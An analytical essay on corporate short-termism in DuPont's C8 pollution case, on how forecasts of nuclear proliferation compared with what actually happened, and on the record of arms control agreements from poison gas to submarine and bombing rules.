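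The large technology companies building data centres are a poor guide to companies in general. They belong to the largest tenth of listed companies, where Asker and colleagues found no sign of sluggish investment, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders. Accounting rules also make spending on data centres easier to justify to shareholders who focus on current profit. A company that spends $6 billion on servers expected to last six years subtracts about $1 billion a year from its profits, but it would usually have to subtract $6 billion of research spending all at once. Pressure to hit a quarterly target therefore discourages research more than it discourages building data centres. Some of the spending may also come from fear of losing to rivals, or from too much optimism. Long-term investments can still be bad ones, and they are weak evidence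 of how a company treats risks to other people.

### DuPont and C8

Roe argues that critics often blame short horizons for harm that companies actually cause because other people bear it. Pollution is his main example, and the evidence on the chemical company DuPont is unusually detailed. In *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), the first version of their DuPont study, Shapira and Zingales asked whether such pollution comes from corporate myopia, bad internal governance or weak outside constraints. The full version, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), draws on thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits.

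DuPont used the chemical C8 (PFOA) to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. By the early 1980s the company knew that C8 was toxic to animals, did not break down and built up in human blood. After its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in unborn rats, DuPont monitored seven babies of women who worked with C8, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found C8 in it.

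That May, senior managers met to consider giving up C8, or still using it but burning the waste. They continued as before, and the company went on to more than double production. An independent panel of scientists later linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice was worth, in 1984 money:

1. Giving up C8 would have put at risk profits of $100–200 million a year. Discounted at about 17% a year because they were uncertain, the profits up to 2013 were worth about $1.1 billion.
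2. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total.
3. The pollution did at least $369 million worth of harm. This covers only treatment and deaths from the six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest, and leaves out all damage to the environment.
4. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring between 1997 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984, this comes to about $100 million. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, shrinks to about $31 million.

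The incinerator would have been worth its cost to society even if it had prevented only a tenth of the harm. Shareholders, however, would have been spending $18.8 million to avoid a possible loss of $100 million. If the managers thought the chance of that loss was below about 19% (18.8/100), they would have expected polluting to cost less.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers probably did put the chance of being caught below 19%. American regulators relied on companies to report dangers themselves, and few did. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont's eventual defeat also depended on a series of unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's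 own lawyer had discussed C8 candidly in emails that the plaintiffs obtained. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced a health study of some 65,000 people.

Shapira and Zingales note that four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time. That figure probably understates the risk as it looked in 1984, because it covers only one route to discovery. DuPont could also have been found out in other ways, such as through a leak or a study by an outside scientist, though most of these would probably have led to smaller payments.

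The 19% figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. An expected loss of business worth another $100 million would have cut the threshold to about 9%. The managers had less to fear than the company did. Most of the 1984 directors had retired or died by the time the news broke in the early 2000s, and Shapira and Zingales found no sign in the press that any of them suffered for it.

No document shows the managers making this calculation. The record of the meeting reports a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. Some of the managers may have believed this. But when DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

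### Patient companies and other people's losses

The same figures show that patience alone would have changed little, although the delay of up to 33 years between the decision and the payments makes this look like short-termism. The table's first row gives Shapira and Zingales's result, which appears to assume that the incinerator would run for ever. In the second, the incinerator stops in 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8. The third also removes all discounting except for expected inflation of 4.2% a year, as if DuPont had a δ of 1. The last returns to Shapira and Zingales's discount rates but makes DuPont pay for the harm to health as it occurs.

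| Assumption | Cost of incinerator | Cost to DuPont of polluting | Polluting is cheaper if the chance of paying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales's figures | $18.8 million | $100 million if caught | 19% |
| Incinerator runs until 2013 | $15 million | $97 million if caught | 16% |
| Same, with no discounting beyond inflation | $30 million | $372 million if caught | 8% |
| DuPont pays for the harm to health | $18.8 million | $369 million, for certain | Never |

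If a company had cared as much about 2017 as about 1984, the chance of being caught needed to deter it from polluting would have fallen from 16% to 8%. It would therefore still have polluted if it thought it had a 95% chance of getting away with it. A company that had to pay for the harm would have built the incinerator even if it were no more patient.

Making chief executives hold their shares for longer might protect research budgets, but it would give them no reason to keep other people's drinking water clean. Faster and more certain penalties would give them that reason. Delayed penalties connect short-termism with externalities, because a late penalty is a weak deterrent even to a company that discounts the future sensibly.

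Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a company known for long-term thinking seemed unlikely to behave this way. This single case shows how lawsuits, regulation and reputation can all fail together, but not how often they do. The same company announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer.

C8 harmed people slowly and in one main area, and DuPont could afford to pay for it. The maker of a technology that could cause a much larger disaster has even less reason to be careful, relative to the harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Shareholders of a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether an accident does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion.

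## Forecasts of nuclear spread compared with what happened

If states reliably take any military advantage within reach, outsiders should have been able to predict which states would build nuclear weapons. Plenty of people tried, and archives have since released many of the secret forecasts. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that most of the early ones treated the spread of the bomb to more states as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to build atomic weapons.

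Healey's rule was probably already false. Two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and they described the country as hostile to having one.

### What forecasters expected

In February 1963 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, sent President John F. Kennedy a secret memorandum on the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had the bomb. McNamara thought that eight more states might acquire it by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow if the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level.

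The memorandum's details were less alarming. Its country table, reproduced in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, Australia's as low and Japan's as very low. According to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021), McNamara's department also gave reasons why states might abstain, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread.

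Kennedy left out the differences in motivation when he defended negotiations to ban nuclear tests at a press conference a month later. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. These figures were totals, though people often retell them as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states.

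In 1970 there were six nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China (which had tested a bomb in 1964) and Israel (which had built its first weapons by 1967). In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion the year before. Today there are nine: the same six, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, plus India, Pakistan and North Korea.

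A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than Kennedy's warning, at least at first. Four states acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1963. At that pace, there would have been six or seven nuclear states by 1975, as there were, but about 18 by 2026, twice the actual number. The spread has slowed even though the technology is now eighty years old.

American intelligence agencies were less alarmed than the president. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a secret estimate from that June, named eight countries with the money and industry to build nuclear forces within a decade. But it concluded that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try unless outsiders stopped it. Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that these were McNamara's eight. The fuller text the agency released in 2026 lists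 Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

In 1966 Beaton, by then much gloomier, named eight states that could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985. In 1975, after India's test, the CIA named ten states that had the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives.

| Forecast | States named | How many have ever built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963 | 8 | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa) |
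| CIA, June 1963, states able to build one | 8 | 3 (China, Israel, India) |
| CIA, June 1963, states building or likely to try | 2 | 2 (China, Israel) |
| Beaton, 1966 | 8 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

Healey's rule implies that all eight states the CIA thought capable in 1963 would have built bombs. More than sixty years later, five still haven't. The short list based on what governments seemed to want was right in both cases, but two cases are too few to show much skill.

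### Errors in the other direction

Yusuf found that forecasts were generally far too pessimistic, and that independent experts erred more than intelligence agencies. At least one earlier forecast had named every state that went on to build a bomb as a candidate. But forecasters were poor at predicting when states would build one, and they were sometimes too optimistic.

Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA was still reporting that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. China's first test surprised analysts because it used enriched uranium, which they had not expected China to have ready before 1966. South Africa built its weapons without the substantial outside help that American intelligence had thought it would need.

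The agencies' estimates could also become less accurate over time. Burr (2012), in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, compares the 1963 estimate with the one from October 1964. In the later estimate, the agencies concluded that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build nuclear weapons, although Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had made the basic decisions in 1962. They also judged that India was more likely than not to decide to build weapons within a few years, but India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989.

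British analysts made the opposite mistake about India. In 1969 they promised ministers at least six months' warning of a normal weapons test, but said India could conceal preparations for a simple demonstration. The 1974 explosion came without that warning. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. It also found that a country's attitude to international controls was an essential clue to its intentions, but that more information about intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate. The study covered only two target countries, so it can't show how common these patterns were.

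Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, blames the persistent pessimism of nuclear forecasts partly on the word "proliferation", which strategists borrowed from biology around 1960. The word suggests that weapons multiply by themselves, as cells do, although building a bomb requires a political decision. He argues that the metaphor leads experts to remember the states that surprised them by building weapons and forget those that surprised them by giving up. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, for example, but intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after international inspections had ended.

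Some of this pessimism may be reasonable, because missing a new nuclear power can do much more harm than suspecting an innocent country. But a forecast that overestimates the risk out of caution is a bad basis for saying that the spread of a technology can't be stopped.

### How many states tried

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The paper's two publishers summarise it almost identically, but Harvard's Belfer Center says 17 countries went on to launch a programme and the James Martin Center says 16, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake.

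About a third of the states that explored getting nuclear weapons acquired them, compared with about 60% of those that launched a programme. Most restraint therefore came early, before governments had spent much money or given a large organisation a reason to continue. Early explorations are the easiest to hide or forget, so the true share may be lower than a third.

Pelopidas uses a broader count, in which at most 39 states ever engaged in nuclear activity with possible military uses, 28 gave it up and ten succeeded. Such totals depend on judgement. For example, he counts Egypt as having had a military nuclear programme, while Jo and Gartzke do not, because its ambitions never became one. They also leave out Australia, whose work in the 1950s they regard as part of Britain's.

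Some states without nuclear weapons tried to build them and failed, so their lack of weapons isn't evidence of restraint. Libya sought the bomb for about three decades without building one, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced it only in 2003. According to Pelopidas, weapons projects have become more likely to fail, and recent successes have taken longer than earlier ones.

### Cost, protection and pressure

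Cost explains less of countries' restraint than one might expect. The CIA estimated in 1963 that a country with a reasonable industrial base could reach its first test for $140–180 million (about $1.5–2 billion in today's money), then make one or two small bombs a year for $20–30 million. Canada could have tested a bomb within two years of deciding to. Pakistan and North Korea later tested bombs while they were much poorer than most of the countries that abstained.

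A useful arsenal would cost much more than a single bomb. Making 15 to 30 bombs a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test, and missiles and aircraft cost even more. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. A small country facing the Soviet Union could afford a bomb but might doubt that a handful of them would make it safer. A government that decided against nuclear weapons for this reason was acting out of ordinary self-interest.

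Peaceful nuclear technology led to weapons less often than people feared. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that these programmes create political obstacles to doing so. One plausible obstacle is that a country with reactors could lose its foreign suppliers and fuel if it pursued weapons.

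Security guarantees, in which a nuclear power promises to defend an ally, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons, explain more of the gap between the lists and the outcome. West Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan and Australia all had an American guarantee, and none built nuclear weapons. In a review of statistical studies, Gartzke and Kroenig report that guarantees reduce the incentive to build weapons.

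Pelopidas objects that Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, while Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes without such protection. These cases show that protection is neither sufficient nor necessary for nuclear restraint, but they don't show that it has no effect. It is hard to measure how protected a country felt. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) had to judge case by case how serious a threat each state faced, how strong it was compared with its enemies, and how much protection its allies offered.

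American security guarantees are weak evidence of human restraint. An ally under American protection still relied on nuclear weapons, and this cost it less than building its own. It had little need to think about future generations, or even to be patient.

Guarantees also gave the protector something it could threaten to withdraw. In the mid-1970s the United States made clear to South Korea that their alliance was at stake if it bought a French plant for extracting plutonium, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. A country with less to lose by angering the United States is harder to threaten, and sanctions failed to stop Pakistan or North Korea.

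Governments have also considered force. Kennedy's officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites, perhaps jointly with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets rejected the idea and the United States eventually decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret programme, though people often cite the attack as a success because Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In such cases, the state without a bomb may not be showing restraint.

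### What the treaty changed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear materials. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Squassoni writes that 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, that membership had reached 191 by 2021, and that most observers give the treaty the main credit for halting the spread.

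North Korea is the only state known to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear member and later built a bomb. This record is less impressive than it looks, because states that want nuclear weapons have a good reason not to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its arsenal. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because verification was weak and several countries with active programmes stayed outside.

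Comparing members with non-members therefore overstates what the treaty did. The treaty could still have changed what governments decided without changing what they wanted. Many states would rather do without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too, and inspections give each of them some evidence about the others. An agreement can solve this form of the collective-action problem, and a patient government has more reason to accept one.

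The treaty's side benefits can work against its purpose. Gartzke and Kroenig cite Brown and Kaplow's finding that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, made states more likely to pursue weapons.

### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden is a better test of restraint than West Germany or Japan because it was neutral, was close to the Soviet Union and had no formal security guarantee. In 1963 the CIA thought Sweden could test a nuclear bomb two to three years after deciding to, and the country's military leaders wanted one. By 1964 Sweden was better able to build nuclear weapons, but the CIA put the chance that it would at less than even, partly because the public had turned against such weapons.

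Sweden's governing Social Democrats were split over the bomb. Around 1960 they put off the decision but allowed research to continue, which satisfied both supporters who wanted to keep the option and opponents who hoped it would lapse. The delay helped the opponents, as some officers came to doubt that a bomb was worth the money it would take from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

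Sweden had several motives for abstaining. Cost was an ordinary military consideration, and some Swedes expected American help in a war even without a treaty. Opponents also argued that a Swedish bomb would encourage other countries to build their own and might make Sweden a target. These two arguments were about the future, and partly about other people's future. Nobody can say whether they would have been enough on their own, but they helped delay the decision until the other reasons had become stronger.

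South Africa worked on nuclear explosives for peaceful use in the 1960s, then began a crash weapons programme in 1973 and built six nuclear bombs that aircraft could carry. An international arms embargo and growing isolation did not stop it. The government ended the programme in 1989, dismantled the bombs and publicly disclosed the programme in 1993.

By then the bombs had lost most of their purpose, and giving them up required little self-denial. Cuba had agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. South Africa's government wanted to rejoin the world economy and had more to gain from giving the weapons up than from keeping them. Many observers also suspect that white leaders didn't want to hand a nuclear arsenal to a black majority government.

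Sweden is better evidence of restraint than South Africa, because it held back when it could have built the bomb and its military saw a use for it. South Africa shows that a country with nuclear weapons can later give them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in 1991, but Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so they had less to give up than a country with the same number of weapons under its own control.

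Egypt dropped its nuclear ambitions even though it had lost a war to Israel in 1967 and knew more about Israel's nuclear programme by 1970 than it had a decade earlier. This appears to count against the idea that one country's bomb forces its neighbours to build their own. But Egypt had asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, and both had refused, so it may have given up mainly because it couldn't get them soon enough.

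### Did the alarm prevent what it predicted?

Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong because people acted on it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground tests in August 1963. In 1965 a presidential Committee on Nuclear Proliferation urged a major American effort to halt the spread, and the NPT followed three years later. Lavoy credits this change in priorities with slowing proliferation considerably.

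These measures probably helped, but they can't account for the whole difference between the forecasts and what happened. In June 1963, before any of them were in place, the intelligence agencies expected no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. They believed that six of the eight countries they considered capable of building nuclear weapons were using nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. The new policies may have kept those countries from changing their minds, but most of the 15 or 20 nuclear powers that Kennedy feared were never moving toward nuclear weapons.

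The committee itself thought other states were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race, which proved too pessimistic. The superpowers kept adding warheads for another two decades, despite some agreed limits on missiles, and nearly all other states still abstained.

American efforts to prevent proliferation also gave way to more urgent aims. The 1966 intelligence estimate warned that the superpowers might not put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims, and Pelopidas notes that American presidents did put other priorities first in dealing with Israel and Pakistan. During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and kept sending aid while Pakistan worked on its bomb. This looks much more like short-termism than anything Sweden did, although a president could have defended the choice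 if he thought the war mattered more than preventing one more nuclear power.

### Iran and the doubts of allies

Iran is the recent case hardest to reconcile with the view that states can safely stop short of a bomb. It joined the NPT, hid some of its nuclear work, and in 2015 agreed to limits stricter than the treaty's. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the level that power stations need. American intelligence still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June and attacked the country again in 2026.

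The attacks fit the pattern of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it fears a stronger rival later. Bombing can wreck centrifuges and delay a programme by years. But other governments can see that Iran was attacked while it had no bomb, and that North Korea has not been attacked since it got one. They can also see that rebels with NATO air support overthrew Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his programme, and that Russia invaded Ukraine. A far-sighted government might conclude that it should build a bomb quickly and in secret, or it might equally conclude that coming close to having one would get it bombed.

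The members of the NPT held their latest review conference in 2026. The previous two, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document, but members did not rush to leave the treaty afterwards. Withdrawals and inspectors' access to nuclear sites are better signs of the treaty's health than whether diplomats agree on a text.

The more direct test of the security-guarantee explanation is taking place among American allies. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in January 2023 that the country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew, and around 70% of South Koreans have supported the idea in polls. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue capabilities related to nuclear weapons, and France offered to discuss protecting its European partners with its arsenal. The CIA predicted this kind of reaction in 1963,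 writing that German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans came to doubt American protection.

Talk of this kind has been a poor guide in the past. Experts repeatedly expected Japan and West Germany to build nuclear weapons, and neither did. But past restraint among allies is also less reassuring than it looks, because they all depend on the same American promise to defend them. Suppose four allies each have a 10% chance of building a bomb in the next decade. If their decisions were independent, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one would build a bomb and almost no chance that all four would. If the American promise failed, however, several might decide to build at once.

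## Counts of arms control agreements and how well they held

Besides nuclear weapons, states have made agreements about battleships, bullets, poison gas, land mines and the ocean floor. Several researchers have collected these agreements, but estimates of how common they are and how many of them worked depend heavily on how one counts.

### How many agreements, and how rare

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She uses a broad definition from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 counted any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. The Treaty of Versailles therefore counts, although the victors of the First World War imposed it on Germany.

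The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, has a shorter list of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database as a comprehensive overview. The later start probably explains little of the gap between 128 and 225, and different definitions probably explain more. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* uses a stricter definition, counting only legally binding limits on conventional forces between European rivals, and finds just 22 since the First World War.

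A listed agreement may also not legally bind all the states that agreed to it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used the Uppsala database to study states that sign a treaty but never ratify it, and so are not bound by it. The database shows 33 such states for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, although current UN records show 25. It also includes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which nobody ratified because the negotiators designed it as a political agreement that would not need the US Senate's approval. The study found that tougher verification did not make states significantly less likely to ratify.

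Whether arms control is rare depends on the comparison. It is about as common as war between states, which is also rare. Coe and Vaynman call it "exceedingly rare" because they compare it with all arming, which took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016 and mostly happened without agreed limits.

Suppose 50 pairs of serious rivals could each limit 20 kinds of weapon, making 1,000 possible agreements. If 50 are in force, rivals have limited 5% of what they could. But if they seriously negotiated over only 100, they succeeded half the time. Kreps's list in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* comes closer to a count of serious negotiations. It covers agreements proposed since 1945, including those never signed, but it still omits talks that nobody thought worth proposing.

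Agreements also differ in how many rivalries they cover. The treaty banning anti-personnel land mines is one agreement, but its 164 members in 2022 formed 13,366 pairs of states, few of them enemies. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, covered one pair, which owned most of the world's nuclear warheads.

### Agreements without inspectors

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted the 128 Uppsala agreements by type of oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body can inspect member states. In other groups, states only report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

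States made 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that verified arms control has been dying out for thirty years, and that it requires rivals to trust each other and feel very vulnerable at the same time, which is rare.

The number of new agreements did decline, but inspectors kept checking nuclear materials and chemical weapons throughout the 2000s under treaties from earlier decades. Once a treaty covers nearly every country, there is less need for another. The 1990s were also unusual because the Soviet Union had just collapsed.

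An agreement without inspectors is not always weak. The naval treaties of the 1920s and SALT I relied on each side's own intelligence to check compliance. Wan and colleagues still list SALT among the achievements of the great period of independent inspection, so their categories evidently leave some room for judgement.

### How many attempts succeeded

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) has the most useful list for testing the claim that technological development is inevitable. Scharre and Lamberth assess 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use. The table groups their verdicts by type of limit, and "held" includes attempts they call generally successful with some exceptions.

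| Type of limit | Attempts | Held | Partly held | Held for a time | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules on how to use a weapon | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ban on possession or production | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on deployment or testing | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on quantity or ownership | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Export controls and other limits on spread | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
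| Ban proposed but never ratified | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 25 held, or about 61%. The rate was similar for the 22 European agreements, of which 13 succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed, although success in that study depended partly on how long an agreement lasted and whether its members went to war.

If states always took a military advantage, we would not expect these results. But 61% is not the chance that states will restrain a dangerous weapon, because nearly all the attempts on the list led to an agreement or at least a shared understanding. Proposals that went nowhere, such as the 1964 freeze on missiles, are mostly missing. Some of the successes also required little sacrifice. No state was about to put weapons on the moon, and when Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, the country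 had no strong foreign enemies and hardly any battles in which to use them.

The rows also differ in scope. Five treaties on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear forces share one row, while the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has two. Those five treaties are the only limit on quantity that had held as of 2022, and the last of them, New START, has since expired.

Bans on possession held better than bans on use, perhaps because an army at war can't use a weapon it no longer owns. However, states may agree to destroy only the weapons they value least. Most bans on possession are also recent, and no war between great powers has tested them.

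Whether an agreement succeeded can depend on its purpose. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states often use negotiations to gain an advantage over rivals, and that an agreement's purpose can change over time. The Washington Naval Treaty saved its members money for 14 years and did not prevent a war in the Pacific. Scharre and Lamberth call it short-lived, but it might have looked like a success in 1930 if judged by the money it saved.

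### What makes a limit hold

Two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, had already looked for patterns in the history of weapons law. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise his work, Watts uses six criteria:

- Effectiveness: states resist limits on weapons that give them unusual access to enemy targets or let them dominate.
- Novelty: new weapons have a mixed record.
- Deployment: a weapon that armies already rely on is harder to limit.
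- Medical compatibility: states are more willing to restrict weapons whose wounds military hospitals can't treat by their usual methods.
- Disruptiveness: powerful states often try to restrict weapons that could upset the existing order, but they rarely succeed.
- Notoriety: public disgust makes a limit more likely.

Crootof lists eight factors that help a ban succeed. They overlap with his, but she adds several about the agreement itself. A ban does better if it is narrow and clear, if it builds on an earlier treaty, and if many countries support it, including those that make and use the weapon. Bans are also more likely for weapons that cause needless suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. They are less likely for weapons that have proved useful or are the only way to achieve some goal. Public campaigns help, but she considers them far from decisive.

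Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can keep it. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, its danger to civilians and its threat to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can tell if others are obeying it, and how many states must take part. For both, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind matters much more than the agreement's legal status. Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet in the First World War without any treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

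The test is sensible but rather flexible, because if states abandon a weapon, one can always conclude that they feared it more than they valued it. The criteria also come from the cases they explain, so a good fit proves little. Evidence from before the decision, such as stockpiles and war plans, avoids this circularity, and there is plenty of it for poison gas.

### Gas in two world wars

In 1899 the European powers agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, with little effect. That October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, who noticed no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops, but the gas liquefied in the cold.

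On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the Hague agreement covered only projectiles, which exempted the canisters but not its earlier gas shells. The British retaliated with chlorine within months. By 1918 the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

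This is close to what a believer in inevitability would predict. Gas might have broken the deadlock between the armies, and Germany feared that France would use it first. A false newspaper report about a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but many states reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They considered using chemical weapons on the battlefield but used hardly any. Britain planned to gas ports if German invaders captured them, and the United States thought about using gas in an invasion of Japan.

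Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was that by 1939 every army knew gas would not win the war and that the enemy would respond with its own. It also helped that "no gas" is a simple rule. Schelling had pointed out that a limit such as "some gas" or "gas only on soldiers" would have raised many questions, whereas enemies who can't negotiate can still agree to use none.

The restraint did not extend to people who couldn't retaliate. Japan used gas in China, which had no chemical weapons, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers throughout the Holocaust. Later users, including Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s and Syria's government in its civil war, also attacked people who had no gas of their own. So compassion explains little of the restraint. Short-termism doesn't explain it well either, since the great powers gave up an immediate advantage to avoid a worse war later. Several of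 the same states had chosen to use gas 25 years earlier, so a fixed human nature can't explain the difference.

### Submarines and bombers

Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, but other delegates voted the idea down. Many of them thought submarines would only ever be useful near the coast. States did have rules for attacking merchant ships. A warship had to give warning, and if it sank the ship, it had to keep the crew safe. But a submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

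German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. Then Britain blockaded Germany, and Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because submarines couldn't follow the rule in practice. Britain had made the rule harder to follow by arming its merchant ships and telling them to fire on submarines that pursued them.

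Germany limited its submarine attacks for parts of 1915 and 1916 after American protests about the passengers they had killed. It dropped all limits in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, and by April the United States had entered the war against it. Of the cases here, this one looks most like a fatal preference for a quick gain, though Germany may have thought it would lose a longer war anyway.

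Later treaties repeated the old rules, and in 1939 Hitler ordered the German navy to obey them, but the order lasted a few weeks. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now report a submarine's position by radio. In 1941 the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Rules against bombing cities failed in a similar way. In 1907 governments banned attacks on undefended towns. Within a month of the start of the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium, and German raids on Britain later killed about 1,400 people. At the start of the next war President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do little to retaliate.

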